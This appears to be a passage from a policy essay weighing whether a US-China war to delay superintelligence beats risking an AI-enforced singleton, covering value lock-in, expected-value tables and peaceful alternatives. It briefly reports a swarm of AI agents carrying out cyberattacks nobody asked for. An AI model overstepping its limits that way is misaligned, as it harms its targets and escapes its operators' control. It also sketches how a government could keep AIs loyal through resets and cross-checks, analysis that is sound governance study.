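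The lessons people drew from a war would depend on what caused it. If an autonomous weapon started the war by mistake, leaders might well want strict limits on military AI. If the war was over Taiwan's independence, they would learn that war is terrible, but very little about whether their AI could deceive them.

The gain from an agreement would also have to be large. Suppose a treaty would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points. A war that added 5 points of risk would break even only if it made the treaty at least 50 percentage points more likely. A limited war that added 1 point would need to make the treaty 10 points more likely, which is conceivable. But that 1 point should already include the chance that the war escalates.

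## How does the answer depend on value lock-in?

A bad world government that fell after fifty years would be a disaster for the people who lived under it, but later generations might recover much as they would from a war. The argument for accepting a greater risk of war is that an aligned singleton might never fall. How much risk could be worth accepting depends on how likely the singleton's values are to last and how people's values would develop without it.

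### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in, based on what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if such an observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run fate before then but would see far fewer outcomes as having a real chance afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this definition to the values of powerful actors. It need not last forever, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

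Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues prefer to define it in terms of prediction, because it is often unclear who can change what. For example, a ruler might be free to give up power tomorrow and still be certain never to do so.

They acknowledge as a drawback that their definition treats a dictator's permanently fixed first impulse the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Locked-in values can be good, and people might want to make basic human rights permanent. Lock-in also does not require a singleton. A world of many powers would be locked in if independent groups settled space in different directions, so that nobody could ever unite them.

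### How AI could enforce a constitution

A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last indefinitely would start by training an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. Written constitutions become hard to apply because they don't cover new situations and the people who wrote them are dead. An AI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders while they were alive, then judge new ones as they would have done. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

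The government would then store copies of the AI in many places. Computers can repair damaged data by comparing copies. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. An earthquake might destroy one site, but only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

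It would be harder to keep the AIs loyal while they worked. An AI that runs an army has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. The government could therefore reload the original AI from time to time and have it check the others. The way the original was told about recent events might sway its judgment, so the government could start several copies, give each the facts in a different order and have them compare their conclusions. It could also regularly reset AIs that do routine jobs to a state it had already tested. If a particular argument kept making loyal AIs doubt their values, a government that was worried enough could ban that argument, or even ban philosophy altogether.

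With loyal AIs doing all the essential work, no strike or mutiny could bring the government down. The government could assign an AI to watch every person, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt it would need to. Stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space might be enough.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are somewhat less sure that AIs would stay loyal. They point out that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and that a government without rivals could run very slow and expensive tests. If no aliens interfered, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They allow for one large exception, which is that if careful moral inquiry leads everyone to the same conclusions, only governments that refused to inquire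 could keep different values.

These claims are about what will be possible, not whether anyone would want to do it. MacAskill thinks someone probably would, since leaders have so often tried to hold on to power and suppress rival beliefs. They wouldn't need to plan for eternity. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suspects it may already be possible to reach.

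### Other ways to fix values

MacAskill describes several mechanisms for lock-in besides the AI-enforced constitution. Rulers might live forever, either because medicine had ended ageing or as digital copies. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. Death may matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Presumably coups, revolts and invasions would remove most of them anyway, but a singleton with a loyal AI army would be much less vulnerable to these.

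Rulers could also choose the values of the people they ruled. Most minds in the future may be digital, and whoever designs them will be able to decide what those minds want. A dictator would then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the dictatorship. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt. New technology would also stop upsetting the social order once people had made all the important discoveries.

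Lock-in could also happen unintentionally. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how social norms change when people use AI frequently, and finds a risk of lock-in when the AI's values don't adapt to those changes.

Some of these mechanisms would work in a world with several powers. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, provided that each could inspect the other's. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, borders might never move again. This could happen in space, where the first groups to reach other stars might keep them forever. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), AI might also let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would greatly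 harm the country itself. That would help several powers survive, but it wouldn't prevent their values from being locked in.

A supporter of war can't assume that a world without a singleton would have an open future. A peace settlement enforced by AI might permanently fix whatever borders and governments existed when the fighting stopped. A cruel government that survived the war could then last as long as a singleton would have, though it would rule fewer people.

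### Why values might keep changing

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson doubts that AI will make values permanent. He points out that nations, cities and clubs can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal. Software is immortal in the same sense, but it deteriorates. He also doubts that one AI will suddenly pull far ahead of the others, and he expects any power that ruled the Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

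The last point is compatible with lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it, since a billion years is far longer than their definition requires. Hanson's examples are better evidence, but nations change partly because their citizens die and their children disagree with them, and no nation has been able to restore its founders from a backup. An institution designed to prevent change might do much better. But nobody has built one, and a government that protected its values by banning new technology and arguments that challenged them might handle surprises badly.

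Competition is another possible source of change. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values, and suspected that natural selection would determine the outcome. Groups that let their successors differ from them might spread faster than groups that checked every successor for loyalty, so the most rigid values could become less common.

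Selection might favour values nobody would have chosen, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (Millidge, 2025). He observes that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without one species replacing all the others. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in ways to counter it. He argues that human kindness, and human anger at cheats, also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. AIs might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with one another repeatedly, remembered who had cheated and could gain from trade. But if they could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, they might never need anything like human values.

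A war might make the surviving powers more equal, but it would also leave them with less trade and trust, so it would only partly meet Millidge's conditions. A singleton would not meet the condition of equal power at all.

Most of these doubts concern a world of competitors, and a singleton could suppress competition. So it is quite possible that values would stay fixed under a singleton and keep changing without one. The case for war requires both to be true, and it also requires the changes to be improvements.

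MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition, so that people have time to think before they make irreversible decisions. Hanson also warns that any central power able to do this could lock in its own values. The same danger would apply to a post-war authority powerful enough to stop both sides from building superintelligence.

### A formula for the comparison

A simple model can combine these possibilities. It uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, and it assumes that an aligned singleton is certain to form if there is no war. It has five quantities:

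- v is the value of the singleton that would form without a war.
- e is the existential risk that the war adds.
- s is the chance that the war produces a singleton anyway, if the world avoids that catastrophe.
- w is the value of the singleton that the war produces.
- o is the average value of the open future that follows if no singleton emerges from the war.

With probability e, the war leads to a catastrophe worth 0. Otherwise the future is worth w with probability s, and o with probability 1 − s. War leads to a better future on average only if

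(1 − e)(s·w + (1 − s)·o) > v.

A singleton worth 0.1 would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, because most of the future's potential value would be lost. The model already includes such a singleton under w, so e must exclude it. Estimates like Ord's, which cover every kind of existential catastrophe, may therefore be somewhat too high to use for e.

The figures in this table are illustrative. The last column gives the value the open future must exceed for war to be the better outcome.

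| Case | v | e | s | w | o must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good singleton, worse one after a war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Poor singleton with or without a war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Poor singleton, war more dangerous | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Poor singleton, war usually produces one too | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Very good singleton with or without a war | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

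In the first case, 0.9 × (0.15 + 0.5o) has to be more than 0.5, so the open future would have to be close to the best feasible one. In the second case, the open future only has to be slightly better than a poor singleton. Someone who expects a dictator to waste nearly everything could accept the war in the second case, while someone who expects a decent committee would reject it in the first, even if they agreed about how dangerous the war was.

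When the two singletons are equally good, only the ratio between o and v matters. With a 10% added risk and an even chance of a post-war singleton, war is the better option only if the open future is at least 22% better than the singleton, whether the singleton is worth 0.1 or 0.8. A bad singleton is therefore not enough to favor war, because war would still be the worse option if the open future were also worth only 0.1.

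A defender can reply that an open future lets people aim for something better. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a good future could be likely even if very few possible futures are good. This raises o only if many people would aim at what is good and have the power to act on it, and people recovering from a war might have more urgent aims.

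Very low values of v lead to alarming results. If both singletons were worth 0.01 and the open future 0.1, war would have the higher expected value even with an 80% chance of ending everything. Few people would accept war based on two guesses about the distant future, and it seems wiser to doubt the guesses or the scale.

### How likely must lock-in be?

The table does not distinguish between a singleton that is bad for a while and one that is bad forever. Suppose a singleton that locks in its values is worth 0.1, and one that fails to lock them in eventually gives way to an open future worth 0.3. War again has an even chance of producing a singleton, and that singleton is as likely to lock in its values as the one it replaced. The largest risk the war could add before becoming the worse choice then depends on the chance of lock-in.

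| Chance that a singleton locks in its values | Average value of a singleton | Largest added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 3% |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0% |

If nothing locks in and the future would be equally valuable in expectation on both paths as long as we avoid extinction, war is worse if it adds any extinction risk at all. People who think that the effects of present actions fade with time, except for extinction, should therefore reject the war. MacAskill rejects their premise. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

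The second table also depends on an open future being three times as good as a locked-in singleton. If the open future were worth 0.12 instead of 0.3, even certain lock-in would justify an added risk of at most 9%.

Values might instead become locked in on both paths. If war were certain to lead to another singleton, the formula would reduce to (1 − e)·w > v. With an added risk of 10%, the values locked in after the war would have to be at least 11% better than the ones the war prevented. The same test applies if several powers survive and lock in their values by treaty, with w as the average value of what they lock in. War would have to improve the values that get locked in, but there are strong reasons to expect a victor's singleton to be worse than a peaceful one.

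An open future may not stay open, either. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly end up in one. At 1% a year, the chance is 63% within a century and over 99.99% within a thousand years. The value of o therefore depends mostly on what people eventually lock in. Suppose half of all open futures later end in the same singleton that the war prevented, and the other half become a lasting world of several powers with a value of 0.6. Then o would be 0.55 in the first case of the earlier table, below the required 0.81, and 0.35 in the second, above the required 0.12.

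### Changing the assumptions

Suppose that the leading country's AI had only a 60% chance of being aligned, and that a misaligned AI would lead to a future worth 0. In the first case, the average value of the path without a war would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. But the AI that people built after the war could be misaligned too. If it also had a 60% chance of being aligned, the two effects would cancel out and o would still have to exceed 0.81. (Here e has to leave out the risk from misaligned AI, since the 60% already covers it.)

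If the delay raised the chance of alignment after the war to 80%, an open future worth more than 0.53 would be enough. If wartime hostility lowered that chance to 40%, no open future could be good enough, because o would have to exceed 1. Even a fairly small disagreement about whether war helps or harms safety research can therefore reverse the answer.

Some futures are worse than nothing. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. If the singleton in the first case had a 5% chance of a future worth −5, which is five times as bad as the best feasible future is good, its average value would fall from 0.5 to about 0.23. If the post-war singleton had the same 5% chance, o would only have to exceed 0.47. But if war doubled that chance to 10%, o would have to exceed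 0.73, and most of the gain from avoiding the first dictator would disappear.

The open future could also be terrible. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if people can't prevent groups from threatening one another, the future could end up worse than nothing. So a low chance of a horrible singleton is not enough to show that several powers would be better.

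If the singleton's average value were below zero, extinction would be better than the singleton under the formula, so the risk of extinction would count in favour of war. This result would be an argument for human extinction as well as for war, which is a reason to check how confident one is in the large negative number that produced it.

Extinction may also be less of a loss if another civilisation would replace humanity's. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacement civilisations would be about as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems.

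In the first case, a replacement worth three quarters of the singleton's 0.5 would lower the value that o must exceed from 0.81 to 0.73. That is a modest change, and it would not apply to every catastrophe. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, which could prevent another species from taking over. People who survived in permanent poverty might also prevent it.

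### What is a delay worth?

A war would postpone the benefits of advanced AI as well as the dangers. In 2003 Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling space later, which he called astronomical waste. He assumed that the local group of galaxy clusters contains about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

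Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

At that rate, a five-year delay is about as bad as an extra half a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk. Even if survivors took ten thousand years to rebuild, the delay would be only as bad as an extra thousandth of a percentage point. For someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, the length of the delay therefore hardly matters compared with whether people survive and recover, and which values they end up with.

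Bostrom's argument favours caution, and a war that raised extinction risk by one percentage point would need an enormous benefit to make up for it. Lock-in could provide that benefit, because a permanent improvement in values would also affect billions of years. If humanity were nearly certain to survive, making the whole future 1% better would be worth about as much as lowering extinction risk by one percentage point.

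### People who are alive now

The calculation is very different for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this view and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. At about 62 million deaths a year, a five-year delay could lead to up to 310 million deaths that would otherwise have been prevented. The nuclear war scenario with 4,400 weapons directly killed not many more, 360 million, although famine then killed billions more.

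Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that with the help of superintelligence they could expect about 1,400. On those figures, building it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. He also finds that the best delay to make AI safer is usually less than ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. If the danger is already low, as it would be with an aligned AI, there is almost no reason to wait. In many cases, the best plan in his model is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it. A war would be a poor substitute for such a pause, because the chip shortage would begin when the fighting did, whether or not safety researchers had a dangerous system to study.

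Even a one-in-ten chance that a singleton's rulers would share the cures would add 136 years to the average life, if they otherwise left people alone. An open future might distribute the cures more fairly, but it would not help people who had died in the war or of old age during the delay. Someone who cared only about people now alive would therefore have good reason to prefer almost any singleton that was not actively cruel.

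The formula leaves out these harms. A fuller comparison would count them against the war, and the result would depend on how much weight they got. If every possible future life counts equally, a very small improvement in the distant future could outweigh the deaths of billions of people now alive. Many people would see that as a reason not to rely on this view alone.

Bostrom does not fully endorse the view that counts only people now alive, either. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse it, all things considered, and suggested that it might be one part of a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several moral views. The view that counts all future lives could weigh for or against a war, depending on lock-in and on how good the open future would be, while the view that counts only people now alive would almost always weigh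 against it.

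## Could the same delay and balance of power be had without a war?

People who hope for a strategic reset want more time, rivals of roughly equal strength and a new bargain between them. If governments could get these by agreement, that would be better than war even for someone who dreads a singleton, because war would add deaths and existential risk for no extra benefit.

The value of seeking an agreement depends on its chance of success. Suppose a singleton is worth 0.1 and an open future 0.3, and a war would add a 10% existential risk but otherwise be equally likely to lead to either outcome. The war is then worth 0.18 on average. If a successful agreement would lead to the open future and a failed attempt to the singleton, seeking the agreement is better than war when its chance of success is above 40%. If the war added a 30% risk, a chance above 20% would be enough.

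These thresholds assume that governments can try only one option. If they could still go to war after talks failed, and war would be no worse an option than before, talks would be worth trying first even with a 1% chance of agreement. But the leading country might use the talks to pull further ahead, especially if AI development remained unrestricted during them.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal. It is written as a story, like AI 2027, but Buteau stresses in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that it is mainly a recommendation. In the story, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their interests and cheat when it benefits them.

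According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the text, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would also find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, and each country could inspect the other's. Sales records would help inspectors trace chips outside the large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all chips. Monitoring equipment, which would take another year or two to develop, would show what the chips were doing.

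Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and have those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. They would also confine AI-driven growth to monitored zones. Otherwise, if two economies started out equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year, one would be nine times as large as the other after ten years.

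This would provide a delay of about a decade, which is probably longer than a war over Taiwan would. The delay could not last indefinitely, because a country that secretly trained AI on the missing 1.5% of chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to build in small, hidden facilities. Arms-control agreements also break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

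Each government would know where nearly all its rival's chips were, whereas after a war both might be rebuilding in secret. The plan is supposed to work even if neither side trusts the other. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that both sides would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. More time and money might fix that. It is harder to answer his other objection, which is that monitoring can reveal cheating but can't give a state a reason to keep the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change.

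Plan A could also end in a singleton. Around 2040, once researchers were very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them final authority over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make policy, but the AIs would refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked launch. If the American and Chinese AIs jointly enforced one settlement that nobody could overturn, that would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Two governments would have shaped it instead of one, which is an improvement, but other countries would get a share of the wealth and little say in the rules.

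### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks only that AI companies improve their models more slowly, not that they stop. One of his reasons is that AI increasingly helps build its own successors. Another is an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

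Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Outside evaluators would check compliance by working inside each leading company with the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

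Pacing AI development would delay it but would not create a balance of power. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. If that lead is seven months, they can slow down by a total of seven months. To get the year or two of delay Amodei hopes for, they would have to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

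A plan to protect the American lead will not reassure someone who fears an American singleton. Evaluators might catch a company training hidden loyalties into its models, which would help prevent a coup, but they would not stop a government from dominating other countries. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead could provoke the war the race was supposed to prevent. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

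Some of the preparation makes sense even for people who doubt that pacing is worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want governments to develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy now, because otherwise their preferred form of pacing would be impossible later.

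### Making fewer chips

Countries could also agree to cap the number of chips they make or power stations they build each year, as MacAskill suggests in Forethought's essay on improving the future. The United States could begin by announcing a limit and keeping to it, and China could do the same. Each could see what the other had built before deciding whether to continue.

Such a limit could slow AI about as much as a war. In the earlier example, the world has 100 units of compute and would have 900 in two years. If a treaty held additions to 100 units a year for five years, the world would have 600. If it then added 600 a year, it would reach 900 half a year later. The delay would be 3.5 years, compared with 3.9 in the example where a war destroyed the factories. Equal quotas would also narrow the relative gap between the rivals. If the United States had 90 units and China 10, and each added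 20 a year, they would have 190 and 110 after five years. An American government might well refuse to give up so much of its lead.

Some campaigners want to go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. Governments would close the factories, compensate the owners and buy back existing chips. If a treaty collapsed, an idle factory could quickly return to full production, but replacing a dismantled one would take years, so rivals would have far more warning.

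Inspectors would have few chip factories to watch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons. Checking would get harder as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a dangerous AI needed. Governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and the people who knew how to make advanced chips. A limit on chips is unlikely to lead to a singleton because it gives nobody a superintelligence, but decades of growing surveillance could still give too much power to whoever ran it.

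### A shared project

Countries could instead build advanced AI together. MacAskill's model for this is Intelsat, the multilateral project that created the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and their temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and those came into force four years later.

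Members of a joint AI project could put their own staff inside it, but they would still have to track chips and researchers elsewhere in case one of them was running a secret project. A joint project is also the most direct peaceful route to a singleton. The members would have to decide whose orders the superintelligence obeyed, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If AI came to do more than 99% of the world's work, that board would in effect govern the world, and it would hand power back only if it chose to.

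MacAskill still prefers this to one country building superintelligence without extensive checks on its power. He thinks a joint project with China is extremely unlikely in the current political climate, though he notes that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of wars. A coalition without China could frighten Beijing as much as the United States alone does.

He also imagines China letting the United States go first, in return for a share of the benefits and protection of its sovereignty. He argues that the United States should accept this deal because 80% of very large benefits is better than an 80% chance of all of them. This deal also faces the commitment problem.

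### Promises that expire

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a set amount of computing. Thomas Jefferson likewise held that every constitution expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

An expiry date could prevent a hasty treaty from fixing borders and values forever. Everyone could see whether the treaty had been renewed, but a board with an invincible AI could ignore the result, so an expiry date works best if members keep enough chips and weapons of their own to walk out. Both sides would also know when the race might resume, so it helps if they start negotiating the next agreement well before the old one ends.

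Countries that make chips and chipmaking tools could provide some of this independence. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in production, so they would have bargaining power while a chip shortage was limiting AI. MacAskill suggests that America's democratic allies build more data centres, and that Germany and Japan add factories for 2-nanometre chips. TSMC's planned factories in those two countries are for older generations of chips.

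This would do little to slow AI unless the suppliers withheld their goods, and they would know what they had shipped without inspectors. It would make a singleton less likely by giving several countries a way to set conditions. But their influence would fade once the leader had enough chips or could make its own, and a war over Taiwan could immediately destroy much of that influence.

### Where diplomacy stands

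Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow AI development. President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" in September, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. President Xi has warned that people could lose control of AI, but his government also rejects calls for a slowdown. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

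Xi visited Washington later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold AI talks in November. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026) quotes Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution as saying the two leaders spent less than two hours in direct meetings. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

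The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such an agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit either country's AI development, and Harack's findings suggest it would be hard to verify. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

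Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's proposed aims as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of these would limit the pace of development or one country's share of compute, so the compact could make AI safer and still leave the race much as it is. Trump has also dismissed international guardrails.

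Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS that a coordinated slowdown might not be the right way to approach China, and suggested smaller steps such as sharing cybersecurity practices. Her approach is more realistic than Plan A, though it would not prevent a singleton. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. Verification would not settle their disagreement over who should lead, since Beijing has little reason to accept a deal that preserves the American lead and Washington has little reason to give that lead up.

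### If agreement is out of reach

A supporter of the reset could conclude that the peaceful option doesn't exist. A treaty that neither government will sign can't protect anyone from a singleton, and war may result when bargaining fails. On this view, comparing war with Plan A is as unrealistic as comparing it with universal goodwill.

Recent diplomacy strongly supports this objection, but the objection also weakens the case for war. Survivors who tried to negotiate would face the same problems of hidden chips, doubtful inspections and shifting power, with less trust and fresher grievances. Anyone who thinks those problems make agreement impossible should expect the race to resume after a war.

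War might make governments willing to accept terms they reject today, but a serious AI accident might do the same with much less harm. Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, and the OpenAI incident helped change his mind about the pace of development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now agrees with him that AI companies need to pace frontier development. Neither Washington nor Beijing followed them. But the incident hurt nobody, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster.

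Talks could also fail without leading to war. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on international control of atomic energy but deterred each other for four decades. The United States and China might likewise compete without fighting, perhaps while threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Would economic ties prevent a war?

Mutual dependence might keep the peace even without a treaty, but trade alone is a weak safeguard. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and that Russia then redirected its energy exports without too much disruption. A conqueror can also seize some resources and use them, as Japan did with Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War.

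Chips are different because TSMC's factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and foreign design software, so an invader could capture the buildings and still be unable to make chips. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, China would have a strong reason to capture its factories and run them. Pham and Scholten found that trade deters military conflict, but that the amount of trade matters less than whether countries can replace what they buy.

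This is better evidence about wars of conquest than about preventive war. A government that attacked to stop its rival's AI would not need working factories, and might want to destroy them. Losing chips would deter it only if it expected to suffer badly itself, and China is trying to become less vulnerable. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to develop its own industry.

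Dependence can encourage war. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to go on trading. If they expect a rival to cut them off, they may decide to fight while they still can. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a few months after the Americans cut off its oil. Tighter chip controls might therefore raise the risk of war, and so might Salib's threat to throttle trade, although he intends it to produce a treaty.

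China can apply pressure too. After the United States raised tariffs last year, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and other advanced products. The two governments then agreed to a truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Mutual dependence seems to have restrained both sides in this trade dispute, where the stakes were much lower than in a race for superintelligence. The restraint may not last, since Trump is trying to keep relations stable only until the United States is less vulnerable to Beijing, Jared Mondschein of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told Hürriyet Daily News. If both countries become self-sufficient, a war will harm each of them less, possibly around the time AI gives them more reason to fight.
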